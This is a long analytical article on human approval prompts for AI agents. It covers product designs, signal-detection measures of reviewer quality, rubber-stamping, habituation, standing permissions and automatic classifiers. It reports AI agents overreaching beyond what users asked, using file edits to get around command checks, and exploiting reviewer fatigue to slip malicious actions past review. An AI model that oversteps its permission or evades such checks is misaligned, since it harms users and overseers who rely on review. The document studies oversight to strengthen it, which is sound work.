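# How approval interfaces for AI agents affect the quality of human review

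## What reviewers can do, and how careful review is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step of a task and carries it out with software tools, for example by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Some of these steps are hard to undo, and many agents ask a person for approval before taking them. An approval interface is the screen where that person, the reviewer, responds. The reviewer may be the agent's user or someone an organization assigns to check the agent.

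People in the field call this arrangement "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three older settings. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a human must authorize the consequential act, and in machine learning, people's answers are used for further training. The user of an agent has all three jobs, usually while trying to do other work.

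Approval interfaces differ in what they let the reviewer do. The simplest only let the reviewer approve or reject an action. Others also let the reviewer correct the action, attach a comment, explain a refusal, or turn off the question for next time. Designers call each of these response options an *affordance*. Adding options may improve review, since a person who can fix a wrong address has a reason to read it. But an option can also change how often reviewers say yes without improving their judgment. Distinguishing these effects requires knowing what each option does to the agent and measuring how well reviewers tell bad actions from good ones, separately from how cautious they are.

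### One request, from pause to resumption

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to send a supplier, Marta Lind, the contract that both sides signed last week. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The tool is `send_file`, the recipient is Marta Lind, and the file is `contract_draft.pdf`. This is the wrong file, and the signed copy is listed one line below it in the same folder.

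Before anything is sent, the software around the model compares the call with a policy that the developer wrote. In *Human-in-the-loop*, LangChain's guide to this feature of its agent-building toolkit, the policy is a list of tools, each set to run freely or to pause. A developer can add a condition, for example to let file writes run inside the project folder and pause them anywhere else. If `send_file` is set to pause, the software halts the run, saves its state, and passes the tool's name and arguments to whatever screen the reviewer uses.

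An agent can wait a long time for a reviewer's decision. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the same sequence for the company's Agents SDK, a developer kit. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and returns the pending request with a resumable state. The application then collects the decision, and the same run continues from where it stopped. An application can store that state, shut down, and resume the run when the reviewer answers. In Anthropic's agent kit, the function that passes the question to the user can stay pending indefinitely.

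A reviewer's rejection is effective here because the check sits outside the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions influence only what the model attempts. But a developer can accidentally undo this protection. LangChain checks the developer's condition again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

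### What each response option does

When a reviewer *approves* a call, it runs exactly as the model wrote it, so Marta gets the draft. The model receives the tool's ordinary result, which is the same whether the reviewer studied the request for a minute or approved it without reading it.

*Rejecting* a call blocks it, but products differ in what happens next. According to Anthropic, answering No without a comment in the main conversation of Claude Code ends the agent's turn, so the user has to write something before work continues. In the kit that OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents, the run continues and the model receives a rejection notice, with default text if nobody supplied any. If the model receives only the rejection, it has to infer the reason. It might look for another file or recipient, or try to deliver the same draft another way.

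*Rejecting with feedback* removes the guesswork because the reviewer blocks the call and writes what to do instead, such as "that is the draft, send the signed copy". The model can then make a new proposal, which comes back to the reviewer as a new request. In Claude Code, adding a comment to No also keeps the agent working, whereas a bare No would stop it. Anthropic lists "suggest alternative" as a separate response in its agent kit, but it works the same way, with the reviewer refusing the call and describing the alternative in a message.

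*Editing the arguments* means changing the call and letting the changed version run. The reviewer replaces `contract_draft.pdf` with `contract_signed.pdf`, and the signed copy goes out with no second proposal to check. The model's record, however, still contains the original call. In one of its two pause modes, LangChain by default puts a note before the tool's result, explaining that a human replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not issue the original again. The guide also advises small edits, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times, which here could send Marta both versions.

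To *comment* is to attach a remark to a decision, and the effect of a comment on an approval is easy to misjudge. When a Claude Code user answers Yes and adds a note, the program runs the action first and delivers the note afterward, with the result. A reviewer who presses Yes and types "use the signed one" has already sent the draft. Typing the same words under No would have stopped it. Versions before 2.1.235 had a worse problem, according to the same Anthropic documentation. Pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment field approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

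To *allow from now on* is to approve this call and remove the pause for later calls that match it. How much this permits depends on what counts as a match. Claude Code shows the pattern in the option itself, such as `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code saves such a rule in a settings file and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, whereas permission to modify files lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic says the program offers this option only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. OpenAI's kit applies the standing decision to every later call to the same tool for the rest of the run, so a reviewer who always approves `send_file` has agreed to let the agent send any file to any recipient until the run ends. The kit also lets reviewers make a standing rejection.

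### How current products combine them

LangChain has four built-in decisions: approve, edit, reject and respond. "Respond" is meant for tools that ask a person a question, and it returns the person's answer as the tool's output. The guide warns against using it to refuse an action with side effects, because the software treats the message as a successful result. If the reviewer of Marta's contract had used it to refuse, the model would have received the refusal as the result of a successful send.

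The developer chooses which of the four decisions each tool accepts. In the guide's example, a file-writing tool accepts all four, a database tool accepts only approve and reject, and a tool that only reads data never pauses for review. A reviewer may therefore see different interfaces within one session and may not know why the edit button has disappeared. When the model proposes several actions at once, the default mode puts them in one list and requires a decision on each, in order. For new agents, the company now recommends a newer mode in which each tool call creates its own request.

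Amazon built the same choice into Bedrock Agents, its cloud service for running agents, as two mechanisms. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them using the example of an assistant that books time off for employees. With *user confirmation*, the employee sees the proposed function and its parameters above two buttons. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains that CONFIRM runs the function and DENY does not. It recommends user confirmation as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

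Under *return of control*, the agent prepares the action and the application carries it out. The application receives the function's name and parameters, runs the function, and sends the result back under the same identifier. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes each step. Before running the function, the application can show an editable form. In the staff example, the employee notices that the leave would start on a Sunday and changes the date before submitting.

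Users who can edit a request can also introduce errors that the agent may not catch. In that example, the agent checks a request for 3 days of leave against a balance of 5 before handing over to the employee. If the employee then changes the 3 to 100, the agent does not check again, and only the company's leave system can reject the request. AWS lists better accuracy as a benefit of return of control because users can correct what the agent misunderstood. This is plausible, but the post includes no test of whether they do.

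The service, now called Bedrock Agents Classic, takes no new customers from July 30, 2026, though existing agents keep running, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. In its successor, AgentCore, a developer gets the effect of return of control by defining an "inline function". When the agent calls this function, the run pauses and the call goes to the developer's own code. An AWS example defines a function for approving a purchase, with an item and an amount. The developer decides whether the person then sees two buttons or a form.

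Google's kit for building agents has much the same division. *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, which still labels the feature experimental, separates a yes-or-no confirmation from a pause that gathers structured data. Anthropic's agent kit offers the most options. A developer can let the user approve, approve with changes, approve and remember, reject, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent with an entirely new instruction. But the worked example in Anthropic's guide is a terminal prompt that accepts `y` and treats anything else as a denial, so a developer who copies it ships an interface with only two options.

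The table gives the built-in options that each company documents, beyond plain approval and rejection.

| Product | Reason with a rejection | Edit the arguments | Comment on an approval | Allow from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Optional | Yes, where the developer permits it | Not listed | Not listed; the developer sets the policy |
| Claude Code prompt (Anthropic) | Optional | Not listed | Yes, delivered after the action | Yes, by pattern or for the session |
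| Agent SDK (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes, through a suggested rule |
| Agents SDK (OpenAI) | Optional | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, for the tool until the run ends |
| Bedrock user confirmation (AWS) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Bedrock return of control (AWS) | Left to the application | Left to the application | Left to the application | Left to the application |

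### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions, or to overlook problems it didn't flag, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers, notably in cockpit experiments, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

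Approving the draft contract is an error of commission. An error of omission would occur if the contract required the user to send an insurance certificate with it and the agent never proposed sending one. No prompt would appear, and a reviewer who had come to rely on prompts to signal what needs attention would not think of the certificate. Better buttons on the contract prompt would do little to help, because an approval interface shows only the actions that the agent proposes and the policy selects for a pause. The reviewer has to look beyond the interface to notice anything else.

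Mitchell and colleagues discuss automation bias alongside related tendencies, including anchoring and approval fatigue. In anchoring, people agree more readily with a system's answer when they see it before forming their own. In approval fatigue, users who answer many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper is a position paper that collects other people's findings, so it is better evidence that these problems are recognized than of how large they are for any particular interface.

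*Rubber-stamping* is approving a request without an examination that could have led to a rejection. It overlaps with automation bias, but each can occur without the other. A reviewer shows automation bias without rubber-stamping when they read a request closely but approve a bad action because they trust the agent's reasoning too much. Someone who doesn't trust the agent at all is still rubber-stamping if they are in a hurry and would approve the request whatever it contained.

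Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias, but it sets no catch rate for those people to reach. Under a recent amendment, the Act's high-risk duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026).

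### Why a high approval rate proves little

Ordinary logs don't show the counterfactual. They do show the approval rate, and a very high rate can look like evidence of careless review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats users' approval of 97% of permission prompts as a sign that many click through by reflex, but notes that most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This makes the high approval rate much weaker evidence of reflexive clicking, as some made-up numbers show.

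A careful reviewer and one who reads nothing can have nearly the same approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. The careful reviewer rejects 18 of the bad proposals and mistakenly rejects 10 of the 980 good ones, for a total of 28 rejections and an approval rate of 97.2%. The other reviewer rejects 30 proposals at random, which gives an approval rate of 97% but stops an average of only 0.6 bad proposals.

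In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are bad, *H* the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops, and *F* the share of sound ones that the reviewer stops, then

approval rate = 1 − [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

When *p* is 2%, a reviewer who goes from catching no bad proposals to catching all of them lowers their approval rate by only two percentage points. A slight change in how often they reject sound proposals would hide that difference.

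Other patterns in the logs provide some evidence of careless review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while approvals hold steady, whether it fails to rise when the agent's actions become more complex, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. These patterns aren't conclusive, because a developer who has seen the same test command two hundred times can properly approve it in half a second. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can learn to wait before they click.

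A *seeded error* is a known bad proposal placed among ordinary ones to test directly whether the reviewer would catch it. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and regard a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgment, to which an organization can respond with a break, a rotation to other work, or retraining. Seeding solves two problems with logs of ordinary reviews. Bad proposals are rare, so even a long log contains few of them. The ones the reviewer missed, which matter most for the score, are often unlabeled because nobody noticed them.

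Anthropic used the method on paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. They changed only the text on the screen, so approving it could do no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the researchers were studying.

How much a seeded error reveals about reviewers depends on how hard it is to spot. A reviewer who stops every command that would wipe a disk may still miss most cases where a draft replaces a signed contract. If one prompt in five contains a seeded error, reviewers come to expect them and reject more prompts than they normally would. Seeded errors also don't measure how often reviewers reject harmless prompts. The study reports how often the testers stopped the dangerous command but not how often they refused the harmless prompts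 around it, so readers can't tell how well the testers distinguished the two.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate, sensitivity and criterion

The catch rate, *H*, is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate, *F*, is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer unnecessarily stops or changes. Neither rate is informative alone. For example, a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything.

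Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to combine them. It assumes that every proposal arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects any proposal that arouses more than a threshold amount. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound proposals and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for bad ones. The theory then describes the reviewer with two separate quantities, the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold.

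The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity *d′*. Put the zero point halfway between them, so that sound proposals center on −*d′*/2 and bad ones on +*d′*/2, and call the threshold *c*, the response criterion. Write *z* for the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. The share of each curve beyond the threshold then gives

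*z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves the sensitivity, and adding them leaves the criterion:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

A *d′* of zero means the reviewer stops bad and sound proposals at the same rate, like the person who rejected 30 at random. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans toward approving, and a negative *c* means the reviewer leans toward rejecting.

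Now compare two reviewers.

| | Catch rate *H* | False rejection rate *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50% | 5% | 0.00 | −1.64 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Reviewer B | 70% | 15% | 0.52 | −1.04 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

B catches more bad actions than A, even though B's sensitivity is slightly lower. B catches more because of a lower criterion, meaning that B rejects actions on less suspicion. If A lowered the threshold enough to reject 15% of sound actions, then under the model A would catch about 73% of the bad ones, slightly more than B does. An interface that turned reviewers like A into reviewers like B would make them more cautious but no better at telling bad actions from sound ones.

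More caution may still be worthwhile. Among 1,000 actions with 20 bad ones, reviewer A stops 10 bad and 49 sound actions, while reviewer B stops 14 bad and 147 sound. B therefore refuses about 25 more sound actions for each additional bad one stopped. That could be acceptable for bank transfers, but it would be maddening for a coding agent's test runs, and users tired of refusing harmless commands can easily choose the option that turns off the prompts. The measures describe the kind of difference between the reviewers but don't determine which one is preferable.

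They also need a lot of data. With 20 seeded errors and a true catch rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 percentage points, so a gap like the one between A and B could easily be due to chance. If a reviewer catches all the seeded errors or none, *z* is infinite, and the analyst has to apply a correction first. The equal-width curves are also an assumption, which real reviewers may not fit.

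Richer response options raise scoring questions that a yes-or-no prompt does not. An edit counts as a catch if it repairs the fault, and as a miss if it only polishes the covering message and leaves the draft contract attached. A needless change to a sound proposal counts as a false rejection. An edit can also introduce a fault into a sound proposal, as with the 100 days of leave. The false rejection rate doesn't distinguish these harmful edits from harmless ones, so an experimenter has to count them separately. Approving a faulty action in Claude Code with a warning comment is also a miss, because the action has already run by the time the model reads the comment.

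Standing permissions distort measures of review most easily. Once a reviewer has chosen to always allow a kind of action, they no longer see later bad actions of that kind. Their catch rate on the remaining prompts can hold steady or even rise while more harmful actions get through. A fair measure has to include every action that the permission allows.

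## Approving, rejecting and "don't ask again"

Most coding agents' approval prompts let the user answer yes, no, or some form of "don't ask again". In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of how well people use these prompts, to explain why Claude Code would mostly stop asking for approval. New sessions on its individual and team plans now start in auto mode by default. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier allows or blocks proposed actions in the user's place.

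### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In the seeded-error study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that the classifier allowed.

By subtraction, the people and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both let 110 through. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the people would have added almost nothing to the classifier on this test.

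The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for a sample this size is about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the result applies to people working on their own projects. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they didn't risk losing their own code if they approved a destructive command. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

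The drop from 17% to 5% calls for more caution because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers each figure is based on, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of seeing fifty prompts.

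The testers' sensitivity also depends on their unreported false rejection rate. If they refused 1% of the harmless prompts, a catch rate of 13.6% corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.2, which is weak but real. If they refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, *d′* is zero and they did no better than chance.

Finally, Anthropic built the classifier and was about to make it the default. The test also favors the classifier, because it uses clearly dangerous commands of the kind the classifier's built-in rules describe. A day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that people tire of confirming actions. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11%, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Given these doubts, the true gap could be much smaller than the one between 13.6% and 89%, but it seems unlikely to reverse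 for commands of this kind.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than single commands.

They may well do so, but one reviewer with unchanging habits could produce both rejection rates. For example, a reviewer might reject 80% of the proposals that should be rejected and 1% of those that shouldn't. That reviewer would reject about 3% of commands if 2.5% of them should be rejected, and about 39% of plans if 48% of them need changes.

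Plans probably do need changes far more often than commands do. A user can send back a safe plan because it picks the wrong library or does more than they wanted, and sending it back is an ordinary way to revise it. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, while dozens of command prompts interrupt them later. An experimenter would have to show people the same proposals in both forms to show that the interface causes the difference.

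Anthropic's other evidence from real use has a similar weakness. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Harm of level 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Level 7 is equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval on because they work on riskier systems. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flags.

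### How people use "don't ask again"

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either run the program with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic doesn't separate the two, although they carry very different risks, since a click may cover only a project's test command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Users' settings files show how broad some standing permissions are. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python command can run any code. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they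 would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent in its "yolo" mode.

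People seem to grant many of these permissions to get rid of the prompt. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

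A standing permission reduces fatigue, but such choices also "silently widen the trusted surface", according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some evidence of this, finding that 80 of the 290 user reports it examined involved automatic approval. Because these are reports of problems, they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

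### When people write the rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) counts the actions that standing rules let through in a controlled setting. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 overreached, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

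Yan compared three permission designs. In one, participants allowed or denied every action. In another, a model let through 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

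| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, with rule setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences among actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

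Few overreach actions ran because of a rule, since most rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 necessary ones.

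Private information is the clearest example. Both private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so choosing "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests. Keeping the choice open was still reasonable, since participants couldn't know what was coming.

It is still odd that they approved so much more often than people who had no rules. Selection explains some of the difference, because people with firm objections could choose "never", which left the remaining prompts to people less inclined to refuse. But the overall blocking rate includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and it was still the lowest of the three designs. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already made the important decisions. Yan's data can't show whether this happened, and the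 three designs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of setting rules.

Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. This doesn't seem to have created the result, since the difference is larger, at 25.0 points, in the original sample alone. The definition of a mistake is a more serious limitation. Yan labels an action overreach if the task didn't call for it, but users may want more than they asked for. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and few of them would call that an error. The group stopped about 68% of the remaining overreach.

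Participants' answers before the task provide better evidence of lapses. Seventeen of the 35 people with standing rules later approved at least one action of a kind they had said the assistant should never take on its own.

Yan's experiment suggests that "ask" is a weaker safeguard than it looks, though it didn't test a "don't ask again" button, which people press while looking at a concrete action. Yan proposes that software detect repeated approvals, such as messages to one recipient, and offer a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues' warning applies here, because if the approvals were careless, the rule turns them into a standing permission.

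### Habituation to repeated prompts

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In the first, people viewed security warnings over a five-day workweek while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight.

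The second experiment followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less and less. The decline was much slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, with a red background, a symbol, or an animation that made the box jiggle or grow.

Vance and colleagues explain this with a theory that the brain compares each new stimulus with a stored model of earlier ones and responds less when they match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier scanner study by some of the same researchers (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure. So Anthropic's "early" figure of 17% may already come from people who had stopped reading.

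An older experiment resembles Anthropic's test. As Vance and colleagues summarize it, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in 2013 showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed at once. A follow-up varied how often the dialog appeared, and more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed to about a third. The tasks differ, so the closeness of 14% to 13.6% is a coincidence, but in both cases most people missed a change to text they had stopped reading.

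Part of the habit is knowing where to click, since a button that is always in the same spot lets people answer without looking. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found in 2007 that people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its option buttons changed places each time.

### Why reviewers miss rare problems

Even a reviewer who reads every prompt is more likely to miss dangerous ones because they are rare. People miss a larger share of what they're searching for when it is uncommon, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect.

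The low-prevalence effect is mainly a change in criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they say a target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much readier to answer "not there", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

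The shift is also larger when observers learn after every trial whether they were right, and in some realistic tasks it disappears when they don't. An agent's reviewer is rarely told whether a decision was right, which should weaken the effect. But after nearly every approval the command runs and nothing bad seems to happen, and the reviewer may take that as confirmation that approving was right. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had people search images, so applying their findings to approval prompts is a guess.

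Habituation would lower reviewers' sensitivity, because someone who no longer reads the prompt can't distinguish a bad command from a good one. When bad commands are rare, even reviewers who read the prompt would expect it to be harmless and need stronger evidence before refusing, which raises their criterion.

Anthropic's figures fit either account. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts both early and late in the session, then *d′* fell from 0.93 to 0.24 as the catch rate dropped from 17% to 5%. If they refused 3% early but only 0.5% late, then *d′* stayed at 0.93 and only the criterion moved.

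Changing how prompts look might get people to start reading them again, but it wouldn't make danger any less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in visual searches, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

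### Why catch rates differ so much between studies

Yan's participants who had to approve each action stopped 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Given the stakes, Anthropic's testers should have stopped more, because the clearly dangerous commands they reviewed were worse to approve than the lounge pass in Yan's study.

Both effects favored Yan's participants. Seven of the 18 actions they reviewed (39%) were bad, whereas a tester at Anthropic saw one dangerous command, which could come after more than 50 ordinary ones. Yan's session ended after 18 prompts, before much habit could form.

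Yan's prompts also described each action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", while the testers had to work out what a command would do. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, whereas each prompt interrupted the testers during a coding task.

A rough calculation suggests that a higher criterion alone could explain Anthropic's result. Yan's participants also refused 5.9% of the necessary actions. Treating the group as a single reviewer gives a *d′* of about 1.8 and a criterion of 0.66. If that reviewer kept the same sensitivity but raised the criterion to 2.0, the catch rate would drop to 13.6% and the false rejection rate to about 0.2%. Anthropic's reviewers could therefore have been no worse at judging actions than Yan's participants but expected almost every prompt to be safe, or they could have approved prompts without reading them.

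So neither catch rate is a fixed property of human reviewers. The 13.6% comes from people who encountered one dangerous shell command while doing other work. Experiments that report both kinds of error are more useful for learning what an interface changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports both in an 80-person comparison of four approval screens.

### The case for asking less often

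If reviewers' attention can run out, designers should reserve it for the decisions that matter most. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this argument in a simulation with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of prompts. Each prompt beyond that number lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 prompts, sending them every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of these ran without review. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, one malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it asked about 26% of them, the attack failed.

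Turan says clearly that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no human reviewers took part. The weak part is the assumption that reviewers are perfect at the start, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in their sessions. If that figure is roughly right for real users, fatigue accounts for a small part of what they miss, and showing them fewer prompts would at best bring them back to 17%.

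In Yan's study, participants under automated review saw only 10 prompts, 7 of them for overreach, but still approved slightly more overreach than people who saw all 18. Showing people fewer, more relevant prompts was not enough to make them refuse more, though a session of 18 prompts is too short to test fatigue.

The case for asking less often is therefore strongest when the remaining prompts also change, so that the reviewer can understand the action and has time to consider it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At OpenAI, the automatic reviewer greatly reduces the number of questions users are asked. In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way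 to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

### What automatic review misses

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can repeat the same mistake many times. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The post acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action.

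Auto mode did far worse in a test built around unclear permission. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that it should have stopped. One reason is that it doesn't check edits to files inside the project, and agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command. But among the actions that the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder requests. They published in April 2026, before Anthropic described in August how it had strengthened the classifier.

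The harm a command could do isn't always clear from its text. For example, `make clean` may delete a few temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden this way, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the 62.7% figure may not hold for Anthropic's own setup.

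Being stricter didn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues' own reviewer model saw only the conversation and the command, it reduced harmful outcomes to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When they ran each command in a sealed copy of the project and showed the same model what had changed, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and interfered with only 1.0% of the twins. In signal detection terms, seeing the effects raised the model's sensitivity, whereas being stricter had moved its criterion.

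These failures are a reason to distrust automatic review, but not a reason to prefer a plain yes-or-no prompt. A person who sees only `make clean` has no more information than the classifier and is probably rushing.

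## Consent prompts and cross-checks in aviation

Airline pilots face something like the `make clean` problem when they approve a change that a flight computer will carry out. The screen shows the request, but the aircraft's behavior also depends on settings and automatic modes that the pilot may not have in mind. Pilots are highly trained, and airlines back up their decisions with checklists and second opinions. If pilots still approve changes they should have caught, an agent's user probably can't count on doing better.

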